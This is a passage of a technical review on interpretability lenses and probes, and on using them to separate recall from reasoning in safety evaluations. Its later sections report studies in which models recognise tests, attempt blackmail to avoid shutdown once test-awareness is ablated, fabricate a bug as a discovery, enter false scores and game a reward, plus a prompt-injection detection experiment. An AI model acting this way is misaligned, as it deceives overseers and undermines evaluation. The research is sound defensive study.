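A reading of a model's layers can be accurate and still suggest the wrong account of how the model reached its answer. This report has already described some of the causes. A tuned lens can skip an intermediate step, the logit lens can show a product several layers after the model has it, and predictions of common words can settle in early layers even when the model has retrieved nothing. Three other problems can affect any lens. Later layers sometimes overturn a correct answer, components erase or replace each other's output, and some of the processing can happen at token positions that nobody decoded. Researchers can check for each of these problems, but no single check is enough.

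### Answers that later layers overturn

Language models pick up patterns from their prompts, including wrong ones. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, studied this in eleven models. They gave each model up to 40 labelled examples of a classification task, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, and then a new item to label. In some prompts, every example was mislabelled in a consistent way, for example with every positive sentence labelled "negative".

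They decoded each layer with the logit lens. In the early layers, the models were about equally accurate whether the examples in the prompt were right or wrong. From a certain depth on, accuracy fell after wrong examples and kept rising after right ones. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, this split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets.

Switching off every layer of GPT-J after the 16th raised its average accuracy on prompts with wrong examples from 37.4% to 47.7%. Switching off only the attention heads in those layers worked almost as well, while switching off only the feed-forward blocks had little effect. Some of the late heads copy labels from similar examples earlier in the prompt, and removing five of them reduced the accuracy gap between right and wrong examples by 39% on average. Switching off the late layers helped much less in GPT2-XL and GPT-NeoX, by 2.7 and 0.9 percentage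 points, and the GPT-NeoX gain is smaller than the standard error.

The trajectory for such a prompt contains an early answer based on what the sentence means and a late answer copied from the examples. The early answer isn't a step towards the late one, so anyone who treats every decoded word as an intermediate result would wrongly infer a computation leading from "positive" to "negative". Prediction depth would also mislead, because it records only the layer at which the final answer becomes the top prediction.

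Sometimes a model correctly drops its early answer. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts such as "The capital of France is" and told it not to use the obvious word. On prompts where the model would otherwise have been at least 80% likely to output that word, the logit lens showed the word's probability rising sharply over the last six layers. When the model output the forbidden word anyway, the probability reached 0.86 on average. When it followed the instruction, the probability peaked about two layers before the end and then fell to 0.22. If the final output were another word, "Paris" would look just like a bridge entity in the trajectory, although the model had retrieved it as an answer and then suppressed it.

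The boldest claim about overturned answers concerns counting letters, which language models do badly. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families how many times a letter occurs in a word, such as "p" in "apple". The correct answer was equally often 1, 2 or 3, so guessing would score 33%, and the models scored close to that. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered 1. Yet at most layers, linear probes read the correct count from the vector at the word's last token with more than 80% accuracy, even for words absent from the probes' training data.

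The researchers conclude that the models often compute the right count, which the last layers then suppress. They say the last two layers of Qwen2.5-3B cause a shift of about 21 percentage points away from the correct answer. The same pattern appeared in instruction-tuned versions and in models with up to 9 billion parameters.

Both parts of this conclusion go further than the evidence. A word's spelling determines its letter counts, so a probe may count the letters from a vector that encodes the spelling, even if the model never counts them. To measure suppression, the researchers took the probability of the model's answer minus the probability of the correct answer. They used only prompts that the model got wrong, so this gap has to be positive at the output. If the logit lens gives both answers little probability before the last layers, the gap will grow in those layers even if they only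 raise the probability of "1" and suppress nothing.

Patching gives some independent support. When the researchers took the output of one late attention head in Qwen from a prompt with a particular correct answer and inserted it into the model's run on another prompt, the model favoured that answer less. A more direct test would be to check how often the correct count ranks above the other two before the last layers.

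### Components that erase or replace each other's work

Direct logit attribution is similar to the logit lens, but it applies the unembedding to the output of a single component, such as an attention head, to estimate how much that component raises the score of each token. The estimate is right only if the component's output stays in the residual stream through the final layer.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear exception in a four-layer transformer. To track how much of a component's output b remained in the residual-stream vector a, they computed

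a · b / ‖b‖²

If b is (2, 0) and the residual stream is (2, 5), the ratio is 1 and all of b is present. If a later component adds (−1.8, 0), the ratio falls to 0.1.

For one attention head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer, then fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention block. Six of that block's eight heads together removed about 91% of the first-layer head's output. When the researchers hid this output from the six heads, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so those heads were responding to it directly.

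This erasure can make the first head look important when it isn't. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and under direct logit attribution the head appears to favour "bottom" over "top". But it appeared to do so just as strongly when the researchers fed it unrelated text. Its output always points partly towards "bottom", and later heads remove most of that output. The logit lens can mislead in the same way in the layers between the first head and the later ones, because it decodes whatever the residual stream contains at each layer.

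Larger models do something similar in ordinary runs. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the updates of successive layers. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, a layer's update tended to point partly against the previous one, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two updates are equally long, the later one cancels a fifth of the earlier one. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, which include many of the layers where one would look for intermediate results. It was absent from GPT-2, so readings of GPT-2 may be a poor guide to how long a decoded word lasts in newer models.

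In Llama 3.1 8B, doubling one layer's update made the next layer counteract it more strongly. The next layer also cancelled some directions almost completely and strengthened others. The researchers suggest, but have not directly tested, that a layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. At "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might add features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next would keep only "million".

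If later layers correct candidates from earlier ones, a word that a lens shows at only one layer may be a candidate the model was about to discard. A word that persists for several layers is more likely to be an intermediate result, though a real result could also disappear after one layer if the next layer uses and removes it. These corrections affected numbers, dates and punctuation more than ordinary words, so arithmetic may be especially prone to such misreadings.

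Removing a component can also mislead, because others may make up for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output from another prompt. A later attention layer then contributed more to the original answer. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the score of the leading token, also lowered it less. For middle layers, together these changes restored about 70% of the lost score. A middle layer that had added 10 to the score of "baseball" would therefore seem to have added only about 3.

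Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar repair after removing single attention heads in several model families, this time on ordinary text. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it overshot, so that the model did better without the head. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from the final normalisation, because removing a head's output usually shrinks the residual-stream vector and normalisation then scales up what remains.

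Self-repair, like the backup routes mentioned earlier, can therefore hide the effect of removing an intermediate. Swaps are less vulnerable because repair pushes the model back towards its original answer. That can make a swap fail, but it is unlikely to make the model output "6" after "ant" replaces "spider".

### Work at other positions

A lens applied at the last token misses anything the model did at other positions. Models that reason in hidden vectors instead of text are an extreme case. CODI, one such design, takes a fixed number of extra steps before it answers, usually six. At each step, it feeds its final vector back in as the next input instead of converting it to a word. It also learns to solve problems in writing, and to reach a similar internal state just before the answer in both modes.

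In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues trained a CODI version of Llama 3.2 1B and tested it on arithmetic word problems. In one problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 more people, and then each of the 8 members recruits 2, which adds 16 people for a total of 24. The logit lens showed 8 at the third hidden vector and 16 at the fifth, but did not show 24 at any vector. Across 1,000 problems, the intermediate results were clear even when the final answer was wrong.

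The researchers then replaced individual vectors with averages from other problems. At the third and fifth positions, averages from problems with the same intermediate results left accuracy unchanged, while averages from problems with different ones lowered it. When they replaced the fifth vector with the average for a different second result, the model gave the answer matching that result much more often than it did with a random vector, although the success rate was not very high. The model therefore used these intermediate results, and a lens at the answer position alone could have missed both.

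In another experiment on the same problem, a tuned lens instead showed 10 at the first, third and fifth vectors. The experimenter took 10 to be the final answer, but the correct answer is 24, and 10 is the sum of the three numbers in the problem. The lens showed 10 when it was trained on the first, third and fifth hidden vectors, but not when it was trained on only the third and fifth. The 10 may be a wrong answer that the model was tending towards, or it may come from the lens rather than the model, so we can't use it to determine when the model had the answer.

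The hidden steps may also be unnecessary. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) ended these steps early in CODI and in a similar design called Coconut. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models nearly always gave the same answer with no hidden vectors, so whatever a lens finds in those vectors is not needed to explain the answer. On school mathematics problems, the models needed some of the vectors. For these problems, the researchers searched the ten highest-ranked tokens at each vector for the steps of a correct solution, and found a complete solution for up to 65 to 93% of correct answers.

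Whether such models go step by step seems to depend on the problem. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained small CODI models on chains of arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next:

s_1 = x_1,  s_t = s_(t−1) · x_t + 1 (mod 50)

Here "mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after division by 50. From the inputs 6, 9 and 4, the model should get 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which becomes 5, and then 5 × 4 + 1 = 21.

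On two-step problems like this one, the logit lens showed the intermediate result (5) at all six hidden vectors. The last input (4) went straight to the answer position. To find where the model used the intermediate result, the researchers changed the second input and then restored the original vectors one position at a time. Restoring either of the first two hidden vectors recovered most of the lost accuracy, and restoring a later one recovered none.

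But when the answer position could read only one hidden vector, any of the first four was enough to recover most of the accuracy. The third and fourth vectors therefore held a usable copy of the result. Patching had probably missed it because the earlier vectors still held the wrong value.

On three-step problems, both intermediates appeared. On problems with four or more steps, the lens and probes recovered only the last one or two. Liang and Pan attribute this to the arithmetic, which is done modulo 50. If the next input is 10, the results 3, 8 and 13 all lead to 31, so the model needs only the result's remainder after division by 5. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 share a factor with 50, and steps that use them discard some information. No step discards information when the modulus is a prime such as 41. In that case, accuracy dropped sharply and even the late intermediates disappeared from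 the readings.

The early steps seem to be missing because the model learned a shorter computation that leaves out or merges some of the steps, not because it recalled its answers. Some of the problems had 31 steps, and there are far too many problems of that length to memorise.

### Controls for patches, probes and lenses

The experiment by Cywinski and colleagues is a good template for patching a suspected intermediate value, because it uses three kinds of replacement. A vector from a problem with the same intermediate value should not change the answer, and if it does, the patch is disrupting something else. A vector from a problem with a different intermediate value should produce the answer that fits the new value. A random vector shows how often the answer changes just because the model was disturbed.

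*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) shows why such comparisons matter. The researchers took attention head outputs from runs with written reasoning and inserted them into runs without it, which made the model behave more as it does after reasoning. Outputs from a different question had a weaker but still meaningful effect, so part of the effect was not specific to the problem. Only the rest can count as evidence about an intermediate result.

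The usual safeguard for probes is the random-label check mentioned at the beginning, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 and called a control task. If a probe scores 85% on the real task and 80% on the random labels, its accuracy is mostly evidence that it can memorise.

Datta and colleagues skipped this check because their test words never appeared in the probe's training data, so memorising words could not help. But the probe could still be counting the letters itself. A better control would be to change the letter in the question. If the probe decodes the number of p's from the vector at "apple" equally well when the model has to count a's, the probe is probably reading the spelling.

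Comparing lenses helps because they fail in different ways. If the logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens all give the same reading, it is unlikely to come from how one of them was fitted. But all three use the model's unembedding, so they can all miss a concept that has no token of its own. When only a fitted lens shows an intermediate, researchers can refit the lens on other data and check whether the intermediate still appears. In the CODI experiment, the 10 no longer appeared after refitting.

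A shuffled baseline scores the readings for one prompt against the expected intermediates of another, to show how often a reading would match by chance. This matters most for broad searches like the one by Dilgren and Wiegreffe. Their search checks ten tokens at each of six vectors, which gives it 60 chances to find a few small numbers, and many of the problems have several accepted solutions. Its success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same search finds the solution to a different problem.

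The study of forbidden words shows how much a baseline can matter. In 90% of the cases where the model used the forbidden word, it had attended more to that word in the instruction than to "Do not". Rana found the same pattern in 93% of the cases where the model obeyed, so the pattern alone doesn't explain the failures. The instruction raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes, so observing this roughly doubles the odds of failure. Any proposed sign of retrieval needs a similar comparison with answers that researchers know the model computed.

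### Whether recall and reasoning use separate circuits

If recall and reasoning used separate parts of the network, researchers could skip most of this work and check which part was active. In the abstract of *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) claim to have found such a division across the Qwen, LLaMA-3 and Mistral families, with early and middle layers mainly supporting recall and deeper layers supporting reasoning. But they describe experiments on only one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and list LLaMA and Mistral as future work.

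They gave the model 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions and compared its internal activity at the last token. They classed layers, attention heads and neurons as specialised for one task or the other, and then disabled each group:

| Components disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised for recall | −15% | −2% |
| Specialised for reasoning | −3% | −14% |
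| Random components, same number | −2% | −2% |

This is the right kind of pattern for showing that the two tasks depend on different components. If disabling one group had harmed both tasks, or if only one task had suffered whichever group was disabled, the result could mean that some components matter for everything or that one task is more fragile.

The effects are small, however. With 30 questions per task, a 15% drop is four or five questions. A single question is worth at least 3.3%, so the 2% drops must be averages over several runs or come from a finer measure than right and wrong answers. The model also kept about 85% of its recall without the components that supposedly perform it. Self-repair could explain this, but so could recall happening mostly in other components.

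The recall and reasoning questions also differ in form and content. One recall question is "What is the capital of France?" Its reasoning counterpart states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. The model could answer without reasoning, by recalling that Paris is in Europe or copying "Europe" from the prompt. Other reasoning questions are translation puzzles in languages such as Chickasaw, which require the model to infer rules but look nothing like a question about a capital. The researchers found a significant preference for one task in 74% of attention heads, but many of these heads may be responding to these differences.

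Their list of specialised layers doesn't fit the proposed order either. The 15 layers that consistently favoured recall range from layer 3 to layer 25 of 28, and the three that favoured reasoning are layers 1, 2 and 18. The study of loss curvature described at the beginning also suggests that recall and reasoning share parts of the network. For now, the depth at which a model is active can't be used to tell retrieval from computation.

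### A procedure for one prompt

Suppose a model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and we want to know whether it recalled the answer or worked it out. The tests below start with those that take the least work.

1. Before looking at any layer, write down each possible intermediate and a replacement for it. Here the intermediate is "spider", and replacing it with "ant" should change the answer to 6. If no intermediate is possible, as with the capital of France, a correct answer is retrieval and the other steps are unnecessary.

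2. Vary the question and look only at the outputs. If the model still says 8 when the animal makes honey, this supports retrieval. Correct answers to many variants that are unlikely to be in the training data support computation. If the model says 8 even when the question doesn't identify the animal, it may be guessing, which supports neither.

3. Measure how often the lens misses intermediates in this model. Use similar questions for which swaps have already shown that the model uses the intermediate. The result supports neither explanation, but it determines how much a blank reading will mean.

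4. Decode every layer at every token position, with at least two lenses and a shuffled baseline. If "spider" appears before "8" and clearly exceeds the baseline, this weakly supports computation. If it never appears, this weakly supports retrieval when the miss rate from step 3 is low, and neither when it is high. The layer at which "8" settles supports neither. If some other answer leads for a while and then loses, treat it as a possible rival to "8" and don't assume that it was a step on the way.

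5. Swap "spider" for "ant" where it appeared, and run the same-intermediate and random controls. A change to 6 strongly supports computation if the controls leave the answer at 8. If the answer stays at 8 although the same swap works on similar questions, this supports retrieval. A change to some unrelated word supports neither, because the swap may only have disrupted the model.

6. If the swap worked, also swap the answer directly, "8" for "6", and compare the layers at which the two swaps take effect. If the swap of "spider" works at earlier layers, this supports computation. If both work at the same layers, this supports neither, since the directions for "ant" and "6" may overlap.

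7. If the lens found nothing or the swap failed, patch whole vectors at several positions and layers at once, to get around backup copies and concepts the lens can't name. The vectors should come from a prompt that refers to an ant but asks about something other than legs, so that they don't carry the answer 6 with them. If the model now says 6, this supports computation. If it still says 8, and step 2 also pointed to recall, retrieval is the best explanation. If it still says 8 but answered the new variants in step 2 correctly, the evidence supports neither.

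## Telling reasoning from recitation in safety evaluations

Safety evaluators test whether a model can do dangerous things, such as breaking into computer systems, and how it behaves when it has a chance to cause harm. Recitation can distort both kinds of test. A model may score well because the questions were in its training data. It may also refuse a harmful request only because the wording resembles its training examples, and comply when someone words the request differently. Evaluators also can't check a model's intermediate steps when it reasons without writing them down.

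A lens could help with each of these problems, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Most of what we know about leaked questions comes from behavioural tests, and none of the lens studies described so far set out to find rehearsed refusals. The J-lens has been most useful for showing what a model leaves out of its output, including signs that it has recognised a test.

### Test questions that a model has seen before

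A model that can recite working instructions for a weapon is as dangerous as one that can derive them, so recitation is not always a reason to discount a score. Contamination matters when a test is meant to predict performance on new tasks, such as finding flaws in software the model has never seen.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* includes a behavioural test for it. The researchers used MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and three reasoning models based on Qwen2.5. They kept only the problems that a model got right in at least one of ten attempts without writing any reasoning, since it could have either recalled or silently worked out those answers. They then edited each problem in two ways. In one version they changed a single number so that the answer changed too, and counted how often the model still gave the old answer.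 In the other they reworded and reordered the problem without changing its answer, and counted how often the model was still right. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, gave these results:

| Language | Old answer after a number change, no written steps | Old answer, with written steps | Correct after a paraphrase, no written steps | Correct, with written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 32% | 20% | 81% | 99% |
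| Japanese | 47% | 26% | 85% | 98% |
| Swahili | 37% | 22% | 83% | 92% |

The old answers suggest that the model had memorised some solutions, but the true share is lower than these figures. About 10% of the number changes accidentally left the correct answer unchanged. If the model solved all of those problems in English, it gave an outdated answer to about 24% of the remaining problems, or 11% when it could write out its steps. With ten attempts per problem, it could also have reached the old answer by chance.

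The paraphrase results are harder to interpret. Accuracy fell from 100% to 81%, which could be a sign of memorised wording, but part of the fall may come from how the researchers selected the problems. They chose ones that the model got right at least once in ten attempts, and some of those successes were probably luck, so accuracy might have fallen somewhat even without paraphrasing. Their conclusion that the models memorised some answers but mostly worked them out afresh seems reasonable.

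The study also used the logit lens, but only to compare languages. The correct answer followed a similar path through the layers in every language, which doesn't show whether the model recalled the answer or computed it. A natural next step is to compare the paths for problems where the model stuck to the old answer with those where it adapted, because the model's responses to the edits already separate likely recall from likely computation.

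A more direct test for contamination is to ask a model to finish a test question. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a well-known set of competition problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, and Llama 3.1 8B in 3.8%. On LiveMathBench, a newly released set, neither model reproduced any problem exactly. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", a related Qwen model supplied the rest of a MATH-500 question, which asks when 2^24 is a perfect nth power, and then gave the correct answer, 7. A model that can do this has clearly seen the problem, although it might still work out the answer when given the whole question.

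Contamination has also affected SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). It consists of 500 real programming problems from public code repositories. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its identification number.

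Recall was especially useful because some of the benchmark's tests required details that the problem didn't mention. One test required a parameter called "edit_only", and GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the software version that introduced it. OpenAI found this by reading the reasoning, without using a lens.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are faulty, for instance because the tests reject correct solutions. These faults are separate from contamination but can make its effects worse, because a model that remembers the expected solution can pass a test that rejects other correct ones.

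### Memorised answers in Qwen's middle layers

Some odd results from reinforcement learning led researchers to look for memorised answers inside Qwen. In this kind of training, a model writes solutions to problems and receives a reward when the final answer is right, which makes similar solutions more likely. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues reproduced this effect but found no such benefit for Llama. When they trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, whose answers it can't have memorised, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. They conclude that random rewards had helped Qwen retrieve memorised answers.

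Qwen did much worse on MATH-500 when the questions came in a chat format, and training mostly brought it back to the level it had reached without that format, which explains part of the improvement. Arithmetic expressions differ from competition problems in more ways than being new to the model, so random rewards may have failed on them for other reasons.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* searched for the memorised answers layer by layer. It treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training with faulty rewards and right afterwards. The researchers applied the logit lens to two runs on one MATH-500 question. The model correctly answered 4 in one run and incorrectly answered 3 in the other. In the correct run, the feed-forward block in layer 19 gave an early signal, and the block in layer 23 strongly promoted "4". In the other run, the blocks in layers 23 to 25 still promoted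 "4", but the signal at layer 19 was weaker. The researchers infer that later blocks store the answer and that the middle layers determine whether the model retrieves it. But a model that had worked out 4 could produce the same readings.

Interventions on more questions provide better evidence. When the researchers restored the feed-forward weights of layers 18 to 20 to their values before the training, accuracy fell from 98% to 86% on the leaked MATH-500 questions but stayed at 70% on LiveMathBench. They also trained a probe at layer 19 to recognise leaked questions, with a threshold that allowed few false alarms. It flagged 79 of 128 leaked MATH-500 questions, but none of 30 from a 2025 competition and none of 100 from LiveMathBench.

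Whenever the probe flagged a question, the researchers halved the activity of the 50 neurons it ranked as most relevant. This made 19 of the answers wrong, while about three-quarters of the flagged answers stayed correct. Either the intervention was too weak or many of those answers did not depend on these neurons.

The study's biggest weakness is how it decides which questions leaked. A model can go from wrong to right because training fixed the format of its answers. In one comparison, the model before training got 78% of the leaked MATH-500 questions right, although that set was supposed to contain questions it had failed. The study also treats the MinervaMath benchmark as contaminated, but in the completion test by Wu and colleagues, Qwen reproduced the ending of only one of the benchmark's 272 problems.

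The probe may also have learned to recognise the style of MATH-500 questions. To rule this out, researchers could test it on new problems in the same style. The study is still the closest thing to a layerwise contamination test, and its interventions on clean benchmarks are a sensible control. Its results are good evidence that the middle layers process MATH-500 differently, but weaker evidence that memorisation is the reason.

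### Tracing memorisation through written reasoning

In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared each token of a model's written solution with its training data to find out which parts the model had recalled. They used OLMo 2 13B because its training data is public and searchable.

For a given token, they took the model's 20 most likely candidates, x_1 to x_20. They looked up how often each candidate follows the preceding words in the training data, and calculated

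score = ρ( P(x_i), f(x_i) )

where P is the model's probability for a candidate, f is its frequency in the data, and ρ is the rank correlation across the 20 candidates. A score near 1 means that the model's preferences closely follow what usually comes next in the training data. In one example, the model wrote that a fruit was "appearing 5 times" in a list, which was wrong. The score for "5" was 0.81, so the model may have continued a common phrase instead of using its count.

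They calculated two similar scores for words that often occur together, one using important words from the question and the other using earlier parts of the answer. On school mathematics problems, the score for the immediately preceding words was the highest of the three for 67% of wrong tokens. One of the three scores has to be the highest even when all three are low, so this doesn't mean memorised phrases caused 67% of the errors.

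A better test is whether the scores help locate mistakes. In steps that contained an error, the highest-scoring token was wrong 31.2% of the time, compared with 14.2% for a randomly chosen token. But in familiar kinds of problems, correct steps had higher scores than incorrect ones, while in problems with unusual numbers or formats they had lower scores. Common phrases seem to help a model when the problem resembles its training data and lead to errors otherwise.

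The method measures how closely a token matches the statistics of the training data, which doesn't show what process produced the token. A model that calculates 2 + 2 would rank "4" first, as the training data does. Developers of the leading models also keep their training data private, so outsiders can't apply the method to them. Li and colleagues did not decode the model's layers, but a lens could complement their scores. Researchers could use high scores to find a few suspicious tokens in a solution of thousands, then look for intermediate results at those tokens and swap them.

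### Safe answers that may be rehearsed

A model gives a rehearsed refusal when it reacts to familiar features of a request rather than to its consequences. If it refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer program, for example, it is probably reacting to the word "kill". That mistake is harmless, but the same model might help with a dangerous request that contains no alarming words. Evaluators can test for this as in the contamination test, by changing one detail to make a harmless request dangerous or by rewording a dangerous request so that it no longer looks familiar.

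*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* comes closest to a lens study of this question. In one pair of prompts, a user mentions taking either 1,000 mg of Tylenol, a standard dose, or 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose, and adds that the pain is gone. While Claude was still reading that remark, the J-lens showed "safe" for the standard dose and "unsafe" and "dangerous" for the overdose. In the version of the model without assistant training, the lens showed only words such as "pain" and "now" for both doses.

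The J-lens reading thus depended on the detail that should determine the answer. Claude may have memorised that 8,000 mg is too much, but recalling a fact needed for a sound reply is different from reciting a rehearsed reply. Swapping "unsafe" for "safe" would show whether the assessment affects the advice. A better test of reasoning would be a less familiar case in which the danger follows only from combining two facts.

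Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether readable ethical concepts affect behaviour. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write a short ethical reflection when someone interrupted its work and asked for one. Afterwards the model behaved more honestly even when nobody interrupted it. In one test, the model summarised work in which an agent had fabricated a software bug. On a scale from 0 (admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting the bug as real), its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after the training. The J-lens also showed more words such as "ethical" and "truth" before the model answered. When the researchers removed the directions for 176 such words, the score rose to 0.22. Removing the same directions from the original model had no effect.

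The model's greater honesty therefore depended on concepts that can be identified with the lens. But the training may have taught it to activate words like "ethical" in any situation of this type, which would itself be a rehearsed response. Showing that a model derived its answer from the case would require finding the relevant facts with a lens and confirming that changing one of them changes the answer.

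A blank reading would again be weak evidence. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a sufficiently practised harmful behaviour might bypass the lens, as line-breaking does, and a well-practised refusal might too.

### Models that recognise an evaluation

A safe answer can also depend on the model recognising that the situation is a test. Gurnee and colleagues studied this in a scenario where Claude Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. As the model read the emails, the J-lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threat". It also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

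The researchers then removed the J-lens directions for 28 words and word fragments related to artificial situations. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%. The unmodified model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but the modified model attempted it 13 times.

An evaluator who saw only the unmodified runs would have underestimated the risk. Still, the modified model refrained from blackmail in 93% of runs, mostly because it judged blackmail to be wrong, so its safe behaviour was not just a response to the test. Besides hiding the test, removing directions for "fake" and "sham" may have made the model less able to doubt anything it read. Removing an equal number of unrelated directions would show how much of the change came simply from disturbing the model.

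The team also used the J-lens to score this kind of recognition. The score is the average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" in the lens, minus the average for 100 unrelated words. They compared it with flags from a natural language autoencoder, which describes internal vectors in text, on transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6. The autoencoder had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions as showing unspoken recognition of a test. In a sample that included all of these, a flagged position had a higher J-lens score than an unflagged one 85.3% of the time.

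This agreement doesn't show that either method is right, since autoencoder descriptions often contain invented details. Experiments that changed the prompts are more convincing. When researchers rewrote evaluation prompts to look like real use, the average score fell in all eleven sets of tests, and the drop was statistically clear in eight. Twelve of sixteen evaluations also scored higher than real coding sessions. But the word "fictional" can be active when a user just wants to discuss a novel, so high scores need to be checked.

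Recognising a test is different from reciting an answer, because a model that detects an artificial scenario may still reason carefully about what to do in it. This is a problem for evaluators because the reasoning starts from the premise that the scenario is artificial, which won't hold in real use.

### Steps that a model does not write down

Evaluators often read a model's written reasoning to find out how it reached a decision, so they need to know how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave nine models puzzles such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?" and had them write out the steps. The researchers trained probes to read the values of A and B at every layer and token position.

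Before Qwen2.5-7B began writing, the best probe identified A in only 17.9% of cases and B in about half. While the model was writing, these figures rose to 97.4% and 100%. The researchers also patched vectors from one puzzle into another, which could change the final answer when done at the written steps but not at the question. So in these puzzles, the model worked out its answer as it wrote and used the steps it had written.

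This is reassuring for anyone who relies on written reasoning, but the prompts included worked examples, so the models had no need to solve the puzzles in advance. The multilingual study tested what models can do when they have less opportunity to write. The researchers cut a model's written reasoning short and made it answer immediately. They summarised the results as

score = ∫ a(r) · (1 − g(r)) dr, for r from 0 to 1

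Here a(r) is the accuracy when the model sees a fraction r of its reasoning, and g(r) is the share of correct answers that had already appeared in that part. If a(r) were 60% and g(r) were 25% at every r, the score would be 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. A high score means the model often answers correctly before it has written the answer.

The largest model scored 0.53 on the English MGSM problems and 0.06 on much harder competition problems. The number changes showed that some of the MGSM answers were probably memorised. A model that must answer early may also work out the rest of the solution at that moment, so the test doesn't show that it already had the answer. The results are therefore compatible with those of Kudo and colleagues, whose models were free to finish writing.

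Neither team used a lens to look for the unwritten steps. The J-lens experiments on arithmetic found such steps in Claude models, and swaps showed that the models use them. For decisions, the evidence is mostly lens readings. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a program, then decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The J-lens showed "panic" as the model changed course and "fake" as it wrote the word "add", before its text mentioned deception. In another audit, the J-lens showed "manipulation" while the model typed false performance scores into a file.

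Without swaps, we can't tell whether these concepts influenced the decision or only described it. A list of words also doesn't show how they relate. Gurnee and colleagues gave J-lens readings to an AI agent that had to judge claims about what models represented internally in six transcripts. On four of them, it did about as well as an agent given autoencoder descriptions. In one of the other two, a model was asked for an odd number but answered 42 because a reward function rewarded even ones. The agent with the J-lens scored 4.5 out of 10 on this transcript, and the agent with the autoencoder scored 10. The lens had shown "reward", but the agent couldn't establish from this that the model had registered achieving a hidden goal. The comparison favours the autoencoder, because the autoencoder also supplied the correct answers.

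### Prompt injections and unusual trajectories

Evaluators can also look for unusual trajectories without interpreting the words in them. The researchers who introduced the tuned lens tested this on prompt injections with Pythia 12B and nine multiple-choice tasks. They added a line telling the model to ignore its other instructions and print a particular wrong answer. They then recorded the tuned lens's log-probability for each answer option at every layer, fitted two standard outlier detectors to trajectories from normal prompts, and checked whether the detectors flagged the injected prompts.

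They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attacked prompt as more unusual than a random normal one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Both detectors scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on five of the nine tasks, but between 0.59 and 0.81 on two sets of science questions, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge.

A simpler method measures how far the model's vector at the middle layer lies from the vectors for normal prompts, without decoding anything. It matched or beat the better lens detector on every task except ARC-Challenge, where it scored 0.57 and the lens detector 0.81. On a set of questions about time, it scored 1.00 and the better lens detector 0.74. The trajectory therefore added little to the information in a single layer. All the attacks used the same wording, so the results may not carry over to subtler attacks.

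This kind of detection can't distinguish recitation from reasoning, because an unusual trajectory shows only that a prompt differs from the normal ones. A recited answer to a common question could have an ordinary trajectory.

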